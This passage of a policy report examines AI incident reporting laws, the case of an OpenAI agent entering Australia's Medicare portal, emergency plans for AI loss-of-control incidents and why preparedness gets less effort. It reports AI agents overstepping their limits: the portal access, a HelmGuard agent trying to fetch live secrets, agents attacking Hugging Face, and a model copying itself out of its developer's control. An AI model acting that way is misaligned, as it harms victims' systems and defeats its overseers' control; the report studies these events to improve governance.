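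California and New York also require very little information. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer may add details later but doesn't have to. Reports in either state can therefore contain too little to learn from. California's ordinary report can also arrive too late to help in an emergency, while New York's arrives sooner.

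The Code comes much closer to serving both purposes. The initial report describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

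None of these texts imposes a general duty to report near misses. Under the Code, developers include data on near misses only in reports about an actual serious incident, and only if the two seem connected. The closest equivalent in the state laws is the deception trigger, which can apply even if no one was harmed.

Congress may also change where US reports go. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might not, because its statute allows the state to accept a federal rule that sends reports only to the federal government.

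### The Medicare portal case

The OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

The next table applies each reporting rule to those dates, assuming that the access injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Because the discovery is dated only to "August", the table gives the deadlines for discovery on August 1 and August 31.

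| Rule | Would the event have counted? | Deadline if discovered on 1 August | Deadline if discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only under the deception trigger | 16 August | 15 September |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Only under the deception trigger | 4 August | 3 September |
| RAISE Act as first passed, had it been in force | Probably, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | 4 August | 3 September |
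| Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |

A notice on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed the other deadlines no matter when OpenAI discovered the access. The AI Act's own standard, "without undue delay", doesn't set a specific deadline.

Even perfect compliance might not have helped Australia, because none of the ordinary reporting duties requires the developer to tell the victim or a foreign government. California's report goes to a state office, New York's to a financial regulator and the EU's to Brussels. California's office could pass a report to the federal government, which could then warn Australia, but neither has to. NIST, NSA and CISA do ask developers to notify affected parties directly, but their guidance is voluntary and was published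 in October, five weeks after OpenAI's notice.

Most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew about the access. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before discovery, and reporting deadlines could not have shortened that period, because they all start when the developer learns something. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have an impact only if companies can also see what their agents are doing as they run. His firm sells security products, but the dates in this case support his argument.

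The hearing took place 110 days after the access. It could still help Australia learn from the case and question those responsible, but it was far too late to help anyone contain the agent.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October to make its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill cover AI incidents. The bill already provided for operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

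The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill had apparently not yet become law around the beginning of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller, who works for the technology firm HelmGuard, also objects that reporting near misses remains voluntary. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and its defences stopped the agent. The bill would not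 require HelmGuard to report the attempt, although other companies could use that kind of early warning.

It is also unclear who would have to report. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not to AI companies. If Australian officials first learned of the Medicare access from OpenAI, a duty that applied only to the portal's operator would have produced no report before 10 September. The bill would also require technology providers to notify customers of significant incidents, but the victim of a stray agent might not be a customer of the agent's developer.

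### Voluntary sharing and public databases

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its slides for NIST list exploitable flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, which it treats as a one-way notice to an authority, whereas sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. The Forum is therefore a plausible place to exchange lessons from near misses. But the list in its slides has no separate heading for a developer's own agents going beyond their task, and outsiders can't tell how much members share about such events.

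The Forum also warned against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a legal duty to report it. That seems right, because developers that expected this would share less. A law could avoid the problem by basing the duty on the event, whether or not the developer has discussed it with others.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also record incidents. Both are public and rely heavily on news coverage. Signatories to the Code are asked to consult such databases when they look for incidents involving their models. The databases are useful for finding similar cases but unreliable for measuring trends. If the number of entries doubles in a year, incidents may have become more common, more people may be using AI, or journalists may be paying more attention. A near miss at a developer will not appear unless someone discloses it.

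### Why reports go missing or unused

Fear of liability gives developers a reason to interpret narrow definitions even more narrowly. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this principle will hold in practice. SB 53 has no equivalent. California and New York both exempt the reports from public records laws, which reduces embarrassment but doesn't stop officials from using them. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who also brings the penalty cases.

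The penalties are too small to outweigh a serious legal risk. If a report would add more than $1 million to a developer's expected legal costs, California's maximum penalty can't by itself make reporting worthwhile, even if the state is certain to discover the omission. The penalties also apply only to large developers, both in California and, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), in New York. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such penalty for ignoring it.

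Reports can also lead to no action. California's SB 53 doesn't let the office that receives the reports stop or correct a model. The office must review what developers send it, but it doesn't have to investigate causes, and it is free to ignore reports from the public. A student writing in The Progressive complained that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes but gives no government body the power to do anything about them. That goes a little too far, since the attorney general can sue over breaches of the law.

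The EU has stronger powers but may lack the staff to use them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended in July 2025 that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people. In the same statement, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they complained that urgent deadlines left nobody at the office with the job of following the frontier of AI development. Such an office would struggle to notice that reports from different companies described the same fault.

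From January 2027, California must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028. Listing the causes and the changes developers made, rather than only a count of incidents, would suggest that someone had analysed the reports. A count of zero might mean only that few events meet the definition of an incident.

### Lessons from aviation

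In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

In 1976, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, analyses the reports and issues alerts. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or a suspended licence. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier for people to trust it with their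 reports.

AI governance could copy much of this, particularly keeping the body that learns from reports separate from the one that imposes penalties. It would still need a separate emergency channel, because NASA's system was not designed to help people during an accident.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names is difficult to trace. The Code was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties, and a description of an unusual training method might identify one of them. Developers would also need a different kind of protection. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the regulator can promise not to take away, whereas a developer may fear lawsuits from victims, which a regulator can't prevent without new legislation.

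Aviation's system also relies on people noticing their own near misses. A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has come too close, but a developer may never find out that one of its agents tried a stolen password and failed. Lessons from AI incidents may go out of date faster, since developers replace their models within months, while airliners fly for decades. And a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, or another agent, do the same, whereas a warning about a confusing approach to an airport is safe to send to every pilot.

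## Emergency plans, exercises and coordination

An incident report is little use in an emergency unless the people who receive it know what to do next. Emergency plans set out those steps in advance, and exercises test whether people can carry them out. Governments have announced several plans that cover AI and written a few of them, but there is very little public evidence that anyone has rehearsed a finished one.

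### What a usable plan contains

An AI emergency plan needs seven parts. The last column of the table gives an invented example, in which an AI agent with stolen passwords is moving between hospitals' computer systems.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the plan takes effect | The agent is active in two hospitals, and its developer has failed to stop it within an hour |
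| Lead authority | Who makes the decisions | The head of the national cyber agency, or a named deputy |
| Legal powers | Which orders the lead may give | Suspend named cloud accounts for up to 72 hours |
| Contacts | Who can act at any hour | Duty officers at the developer, the cloud providers and the hospitals |
| Containment options | What to try, starting with the least disruptive | Revoke passwords, then suspend accounts, then disconnect networks |
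| Public communication | Who speaks, and through which channels | The health ministry, by radio and on hospitals' own websites |
| End condition | When the emergency is over | Hospitals have replaced all passwords, and nobody has seen the agent for 48 hours |

Triggers are one of the least developed parts of emergency plans. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should start an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Officials would therefore have to argue about whether an event was an emergency while an AI agent kept spreading.

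*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It calls an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. An emergency plan is most useful for bounded loss of control, since ordinary incident response can handle a deviation and no plan would help after extinction.

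Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. This works for classifying an event afterwards but makes a poor trigger, because losses can take weeks to add up. The hospital example uses persistence as its trigger, which is more practical because responders may know within an hour that the developer has tried and failed to stop an agent.

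A trigger can also depend on a pattern of smaller events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings by level. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 3 requires multiple incidents with a consistent pattern, and level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A government could brief its emergency staff at level 2, call them together at level 3 and activate its plan at level 4. But the first serious incident may come before any smaller ones, so the plan would also need a trigger for a single fast event.

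A low trigger causes false alarms, and Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. One solution is to use two triggers. The lower one only brings the right people onto a call, so a false alarm takes an hour of their time. The higher one allows the lead official to suspend accounts or disconnect networks.

Contact lists are less reliable than they seem. If five organisations must act and each one's duty officer answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time, all five will answer in time in only 59% of emergencies. Adding an equally reliable deputy at each organisation raises this to 95%, provided that the officer and deputy don't tend to be unavailable at the same time.

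Containment options need to include measures taken outside the developer. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is impossible. For the latter, it recommends investing in resilience immediately, to restrict what an AI system could attack. An emergency plan can't substitute for this work, which has to happen before the emergency.

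Some containment options are very disruptive. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Shutting down a website protects it from attack but cuts off its users. A plan should therefore state which services must stay online, who may switch off the others, and what must be repaired before they come back online.

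Public communication is harder when anyone can generate convincing false messages. The forum post *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance* asks who would speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds". Naming a spokesperson is only a partial solution, because an attacker could imitate that person. People also need to know in advance where to check a message, such as a particular radio station.

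The end condition should distinguish between the emergency powers and the investigation. Staff may need to spend months looking for hidden access that an agent may have left behind, but that search doesn't justify keeping customers' accounts suspended the whole time.

### What governments have prepared

The table covers the main arrangements with public information as of late November 2026. Where an entry is marked "No public evidence", officials may still have done the work in private.

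| Arrangement | Written | Staffed | Rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Yes | By an existing agency | Before publication |
| China's emergency plan and AI guidelines | Yes | By existing emergency bodies | No public evidence |
| UK plan for incidents with AI agents | In progress | By existing bodies | No public evidence |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in principle | No public evidence | No public evidence |

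CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the furthest along. In June 2024 it rehearsed an AI security incident with more than 50 participants from government and industry. It held a second exercise that autumn and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an AI-related cyber incident and what CISA will do with it. The exercises helped shape the playbook but did not test the finished version. The playbook is narrower than an emergency plan because it gives nobody the power to order a shutdown.

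*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. It recommended preparing for worst cases as well as plausible ones, as governments do for terrorism and pandemics. RAND has since run "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, in which participants play senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a government response to an acute crisis caused by frontier AI. Such exercises can reveal that officials lack necessary powers or information, but they can test a response plan only if one already exists.

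China added AI to its general emergency system in February 2025, when its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and give providers protocols for each phase from preparation to recovery. China does not have to invent a chain of command because it is using an existing system, but Zhang and colleagues consider its preparedness mechanisms for AI underdeveloped.

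They also use "emergency preparedness" to mean measures that make an emergency less likely, and compare their proposals to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Under the timing rule, most of their recommendations are prevention, including tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards at set thresholds. A Chinese developer could adopt all of them and still have no plan for responding if its safeguards fail.

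On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the UK government was "developing our plans" for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Narayan gave no completion date for the plans and mentioned no exercise. Preventive work was much further along, as Narayan's statement also reported that two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

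The UK also has not yet announced who would lead the response. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute will work it out together, while the security minister runs a separate programme against cyberattacks. All have relevant expertise, but in an emergency one person must be able to choose between their recommendations.

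On 24 October, the government promised an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats. Some of the institute's money may support the response plans it is helping to write, but the government did not announce a separate sum for them.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which Washington refers to "SI incidents" and Beijing to "AI incidents", and neither defines its term.

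The warning channel between the United States and China was still unfinished in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct way to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practices for testing models. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, where Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet.

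Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, and it did not specify whom an official in Beijing should call about a runaway agent. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

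A working channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could call early to explain that it was an accident and help stop the agent. But calling would also reveal something about the company's capabilities and failures, so each government has a reason to wait until it is certain.

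A hotline also depends on people answering it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, which at least showed that the equipment worked and someone was on duty. Regular test calls between Washington and Beijing would be a good sign that the AI channel was operating and not merely announced.

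### Lessons from nuclear safety and public health

Governments have solved parts of this coordination problem before. Mengesha cites a shared scale for nuclear events, deadlines for reporting health emergencies, and a designated US agency that brings together the operators in each critical sector.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. It gives officials in different countries shared terms for describing an event, so they do not have to negotiate them during a crisis. But ratings can change a great deal as evidence arrives. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the earthquake, to 7. The scale's manual warns against using it to decide on emergency measures, because it was designed for communication. Officials using an AI severity scale would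 face the same problem if they waited for an accurate rating before acting.

The International Health Regulations require a country to assess a possible international health emergency within 48 hours of learning about it and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. This worked well at the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic. US laboratories confirmed the first two cases of the new virus on 15 and 17 April, and the United States notified the WHO on 18 April. The WHO declared an emergency a week later. The early warning gave other countries time to look for cases and start work on a vaccine, though it did not stop the virus from spreading.

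The Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed that prompt notification is not enough. Guinea reported its outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later, when more than 900 people had died. An AI reporting deadline could fail in the same way if the recipient has no deadline of its own for deciding what to do.

The health regulations also had the advantage that laboratories can usually identify a virus, whereas it may be unclear what kind of emergency an AI incident is. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Another example is a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, which could be a matter for either the cyber agency or the health ministry. A plan could avoid disputes over which agency is in charge by making the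 one that receives the first report responsible until it formally hands the case over.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's own proposal would have organisations show each other their plans before a crisis. A public authority would run the registry in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating membership writes a library of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file what they would do in each scenario.
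3. The authority compares the filings and looks for gaps, duplication and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents reveal problems, and the panel updates the scenarios.

Each filing follows an if-then form. It specifies a threshold, the action that the organisation will take once an event crosses it, and the resources set aside for that action. Mengesha does not include a completed example, but one from a cloud provider might look like this:

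| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI agent uses stolen passwords to enter several customers' accounts |
| If | The agent is in at least three accounts, and its developer has not stopped it within 30 minutes |
| Then | Suspend the affected accounts, preserve the logs, and call the developer and the national cyber agency |
| Deadline | 15 minutes after the trigger |
| Resources | Two engineers on call at all hours |
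| Needs from others | The developer identifies the agent; customers have a way to work offline |
| Ends when | Customers have new passwords, and the agent has been inactive for 24 hours |

Suppose a hospital using this provider files a plan to switch to paper records within two hours of losing its system. The provider would suspend the hospital's account within 15 minutes of the trigger, so the hospital might have no usable records for two hours. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but the authority would see the conflict when it compared them. It could then ask the provider to keep a read-only copy available or the hospital to print essential records every day.

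The scenario library could be public, but only the organisations involved and the authority would have access to the filings. This restriction is sensible because an attacker would benefit from knowing that the provider waits 30 minutes for the developer. It also makes the plans harder for outsiders to criticise.

Mengesha suggests that organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. Another suggested incentive is a bond that organisations would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. A bond makes a promise more credible but gives the organisation a reason to choose a trigger that will almost never be met. The authority would therefore have to judge the trigger before accepting the bond, which requires expertise it may not have.

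He also admits that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios may be too narrow to include the next emergency, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Officials may mistake the filings for preparation and become overconfident. Companies could pressure the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios, and agencies could use it to expand their authority.

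Rivalry between countries makes a worldwide registry unlikely, so he proposes starting within one country, one sector or a pair of allies. The smallest useful version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the filings and regular tabletop exercises. A cyber agency could test this cheaply by inviting one developer, two cloud providers and a few hospitals to run the same exercise before and after they exchange plans. If they made as many conflicting decisions the second time, the registry would not be worth expanding in that form.

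### Emergency powers

A lead official without legal powers can only ask companies for help. They may agree, but a cloud provider that suspends a customer's account risks a lawsuit if the customer turns out to have done nothing wrong. A legal order would protect the provider, so it would not have to weigh that risk during an emergency. It would also bind a company that refused to help.

The case against emergency powers is that governments may misuse them or keep them too long. An official could call a model dangerous because it embarrassed the government, or use a brief cyber incident to justify months of control over a company. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 and was still renewing it more than four decades later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed limits on the triggers, scope and duration of emergency powers over AI.

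These limits involve trade-offs. A trigger that requires proof of many deaths would prevent most misuse, but the order would come too late for many of the victims. Anthropic's draft federal bill instead allows a block when there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of such harm, and it requires a federal judge to approve the block. Judicial approval checks the government but takes time, and officials and companies may disagree about what was foreseeable.

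Open-weight models make it difficult to decide whom an emergency shutdown order should cover. An order that applies only to the developer can't stop copies running elsewhere. Extending it to every cloud provider would reach more copies, but it would also affect many more businesses that have done nothing wrong. Limiting orders to accounts and systems with evidence of harmful activity would reduce the damage from mistakes, but it would miss copies that nobody had found.

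Limiting how long emergency orders last is the best way to balance speed against misuse. A government could have a narrow power that is easy to invoke, such as suspending named accounts for 72 hours, and need a judge's approval to go further. The order would lapse automatically, so the government would have to justify extending it. A later review could compensate customers for mistaken suspensions. This would not prevent all abuse, but a government could do much less harm with a 72-hour order than with an open-ended one.

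US federal politics are currently unfavorable to such powers. President Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also wanted people to watch it carefully. But California's governor has recommended giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown.

### Judging a plan by its exercises

An exercise can show whether the seven parts of a plan work together. Before it starts, the organisers should decide what to measure, because almost any discussion can look productive afterwards. Time is a good first measure, and the next table gives invented times, in minutes, for two versions of the hospital plan.

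| Step | Approval sought during the event | Suspension approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the trigger has been met | 20 | 20 |
| Reach the lead official | 45 | 10 |
| Get legal approval | 90 | 0 |
| Suspend the accounts | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 185 | 60 |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged roughly four actions a minute. At that rate, an agent would take 740 actions before the first team suspended the accounts and 240 before the second did. Most of the difference comes from legal approval, so better monitoring software would do little to speed up the first team. An exercise that records only whether the team eventually contained the agent would not show this delay or its cause.

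Scoring exercises only on speed would reward a team that shuts everything down at the first alert. Some exercises should therefore include a false alarm or an event that the developer can handle without help. The organisers can count unnecessary suspensions as well as late ones, and record how many patients or customers each decision would have affected. Exercises should also continue to the end of the emergency, to test whether the team restores services and gives up its powers on time.

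A realistic exercise includes things going wrong. The lead official might be on a flight, the developer's contact might have left the company, and a fake statement from the health minister might be circulating. If participants know the script beforehand, they will prepare for it. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers train regularly on their escalation protocols. Some of that training should happen at night and without warning.

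A tabletop exercise tests only decisions, so the organisers should check its timings against technical drills, in case a technical step planned for 30 minutes takes three hours.

Repeated exercises can show whether a plan is improving if they use different scenarios and are scored in the same way by people who did not write the plan. The organisers should list the faults after each exercise and check at the next one whether someone has fixed them. If the team can't reach the developer in March and fails again for the same reason in September, the exercises are using staff time without making anyone better prepared.

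## Why mitigation and preparedness receive less effort

How to correct the imbalance depends on its cause. If cloud providers neglect emergency planning because other companies would get most of the benefit, a levy or a legal duty could help. Extra money would achieve little if a ministry can't hire anyone to spend it. There are at least eight plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. Researchers have tested almost none of them in AI governance, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory games and disaster policy.

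### Costs that one organisation pays for everyone

Mengesha's main explanation is that the costs of readiness fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity, while the benefits spread across society. Each organisation therefore has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose ten cloud providers could each pay $2 million a year for a team that can cut off a runaway AI agent at any hour. Each team averts $10 million in expected damage, spread evenly over the ten companies (all figures are invented). A provider's yearly gain or loss would be:

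| Choice | The other nine pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a team | Gain of $8 million | Loss of $1 million |
| Don't pay | Gain of $9 million | Nothing |

A provider is $1 million better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody has a team, and each misses out on the $8 million it could have gained.

This explanation also applies to prevention. A developer that tests its model carefully protects everyone else too, and two of the costs that Mengesha lists, slower development and narrower deployment, are costs of prevention. Free-riding alone would therefore lead to too little prevention, mitigation and preparedness. It explains the imbalance only if those who pay for prevention get back more of the benefit than those who pay for the other two. Liability and reputation may have this effect, since people would associate a disaster with the developer.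 If testing also costs $2 million and averts $10 million in damage, and $3 million of that damage would have been the developer's own lawsuits and lost customers, the developer will test without being told to, but it still won't pay for the standby team.

Some preparation also benefits mainly the organisation that does it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can give a company or country a competitive advantage because it loses less of AI's benefits to accidents. A hospital's backups mainly benefit the hospital, so free-riding is a poor explanation when a hospital lacks them. Jackson cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Much of the damage from an agent's mistakes would fall on the company using it, so haste or inexperience seems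 a likelier explanation than free-riding for the lack of mature governance.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Mengesha adds that people cooperate less when they don't know where the danger begins. He cites one of two experiments on climate tipping points that used the same game.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges before they bought any chips.

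| Uncertainty | Groups certain to suffer the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15) | 2 of 10 | 151 chips |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 0 of 10 | 156 chips |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 9 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Both | 7 of 10 | 80 chips |

The four remaining groups with an uncertain threshold still had at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher group targets, averaging 166 chips, but contributed less than half of that.

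*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, each additional chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. A self-interested student will therefore buy one only if 15/*w* exceeds 0.95, so *w* must be below about 15.8.

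The results fitted this closely. With a range of 10 chips (145 to 155), four of ten groups avoided the loss for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With ranges of 20 chips (140 to 160) and 30 chips, all ten groups failed in each case. The experiment had 500 participants in five versions. Its results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

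These experiments are hard to apply to preparedness because they test only prevention. The chips avert the loss, which counts as prevention under the timing rule, and the students had no way to pay for a smaller loss, which would have been mitigation. The experiments therefore help explain why groups do too little prevention, but not why they do even less mitigation and preparedness. People who can't locate a threshold might be expected to want more mitigation, since they are less likely to stay on the safe side of it.

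The results apply more directly when preparedness itself depends on reaching a threshold. An emergency shutdown may work only if enough cloud providers can cut off the agent, and possibly nobody knows whether that means six of the ten or all of them. Mengesha's registry of response plans is one remedy. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that early signals of willingness to contribute helped groups in a similar experiment, which offers some support for the registry. But 82% of the students who faced only an uncertain threshold in the 2012 game contributed less than they had pledged. A plan may therefore need a penalty for failing to carry it out, such as the bond Mengesha suggests.

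### A few developers and thousands of organisations

A regulator with twenty inspectors could assign at least one to each of the dozen developers that have published safety frameworks. If the same inspectors had to supervise the 6,000 public bodies covered by the UK's vulnerability scanning service, each would be responsible for 300.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI companies are tempting because they need less coordination than resilience does. Resilience requires legislators, several agencies and many local organisations to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government has become bad at such coordination after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. A president can act against an AI company without Congress, for example under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers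 over private industry. They also call restrictions "morally satisfying", because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

This is a political argument rather than a measurement, and one of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples weakens it. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on transparency and audits either, although people on both sides of their debate support these measures. Transparency and audits are mostly preventive or cross-cutting and would bind only a few companies. Weak state capacity seems to hold back anything that needs Congress, not only mitigation and preparedness. Kapoor and Narayanan also count DNA screening and the search for software flaws as resilience, but both are prevention under the timing rule. Their argument therefore explains why effort stays with developers better than it explains why effort goes to prevention.

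Some improvements don't require thousands of organisations to coordinate. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the internet became safer through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and rewards for people who reported flaws. This way, a few software suppliers could protect millions of users. The UK's scanning service also covers its 6,000 bodies centrally, so a government with few staff may do best by building central services.

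Tests may also attract more effort because they produce scores, even though the disasters they prevent are as invisible as the damage that emergency plans avoid. Preparedness could be scored too, for example by hospitals' recovery times, so its lack of numbers is partly a choice about which data to collect. There appears to be no study of whether funders would treat tests and preparedness more equally if both had comparable figures.

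### Reasons not to plan

Companies may prefer not to state how they would respond to an emergency. Mengesha argues that vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger for a response limits what managers can do later. A badly chosen trigger also causes problems, either by raising false alarms or by missing real harm.

But developers have published capability thresholds, which also limit their managers' discretion, and Anthropic has already removed one of its thresholds. Even if companies want discretion, that wish may affect prevention as much as preparedness. Companies may also want secrecy to keep their plans from attackers. A regulator could help tell whether a company wants discretion or security by offering to receive its plans in confidence. A company worried only about attackers should accept if it trusts the regulator's security.

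People who believe that some catastrophes allow no recovery also tend to favour prevention. Someone who thinks mainly about human extinction has little reason to fund a recovery plan. OpenAI's framework prioritises harms that are instantaneous or irremediable. Mengesha accepts that prevention comes first for existential risk, but his claim is about where additional effort would do the most good.

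Jackson finds that much strategic thinking about AI concentrates on the extremes of extinction or abundance. He expects many accidents in between, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. He cites Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems with little slack will have some accidents whatever safety devices they use. These accidents don't refute the case for concentrating on extremes, because one extinction could outweigh them all. A better argument for mitigation and preparedness is that an event that becomes unrecoverable may still be recoverable early on, such as in the first hours after an agent escapes.

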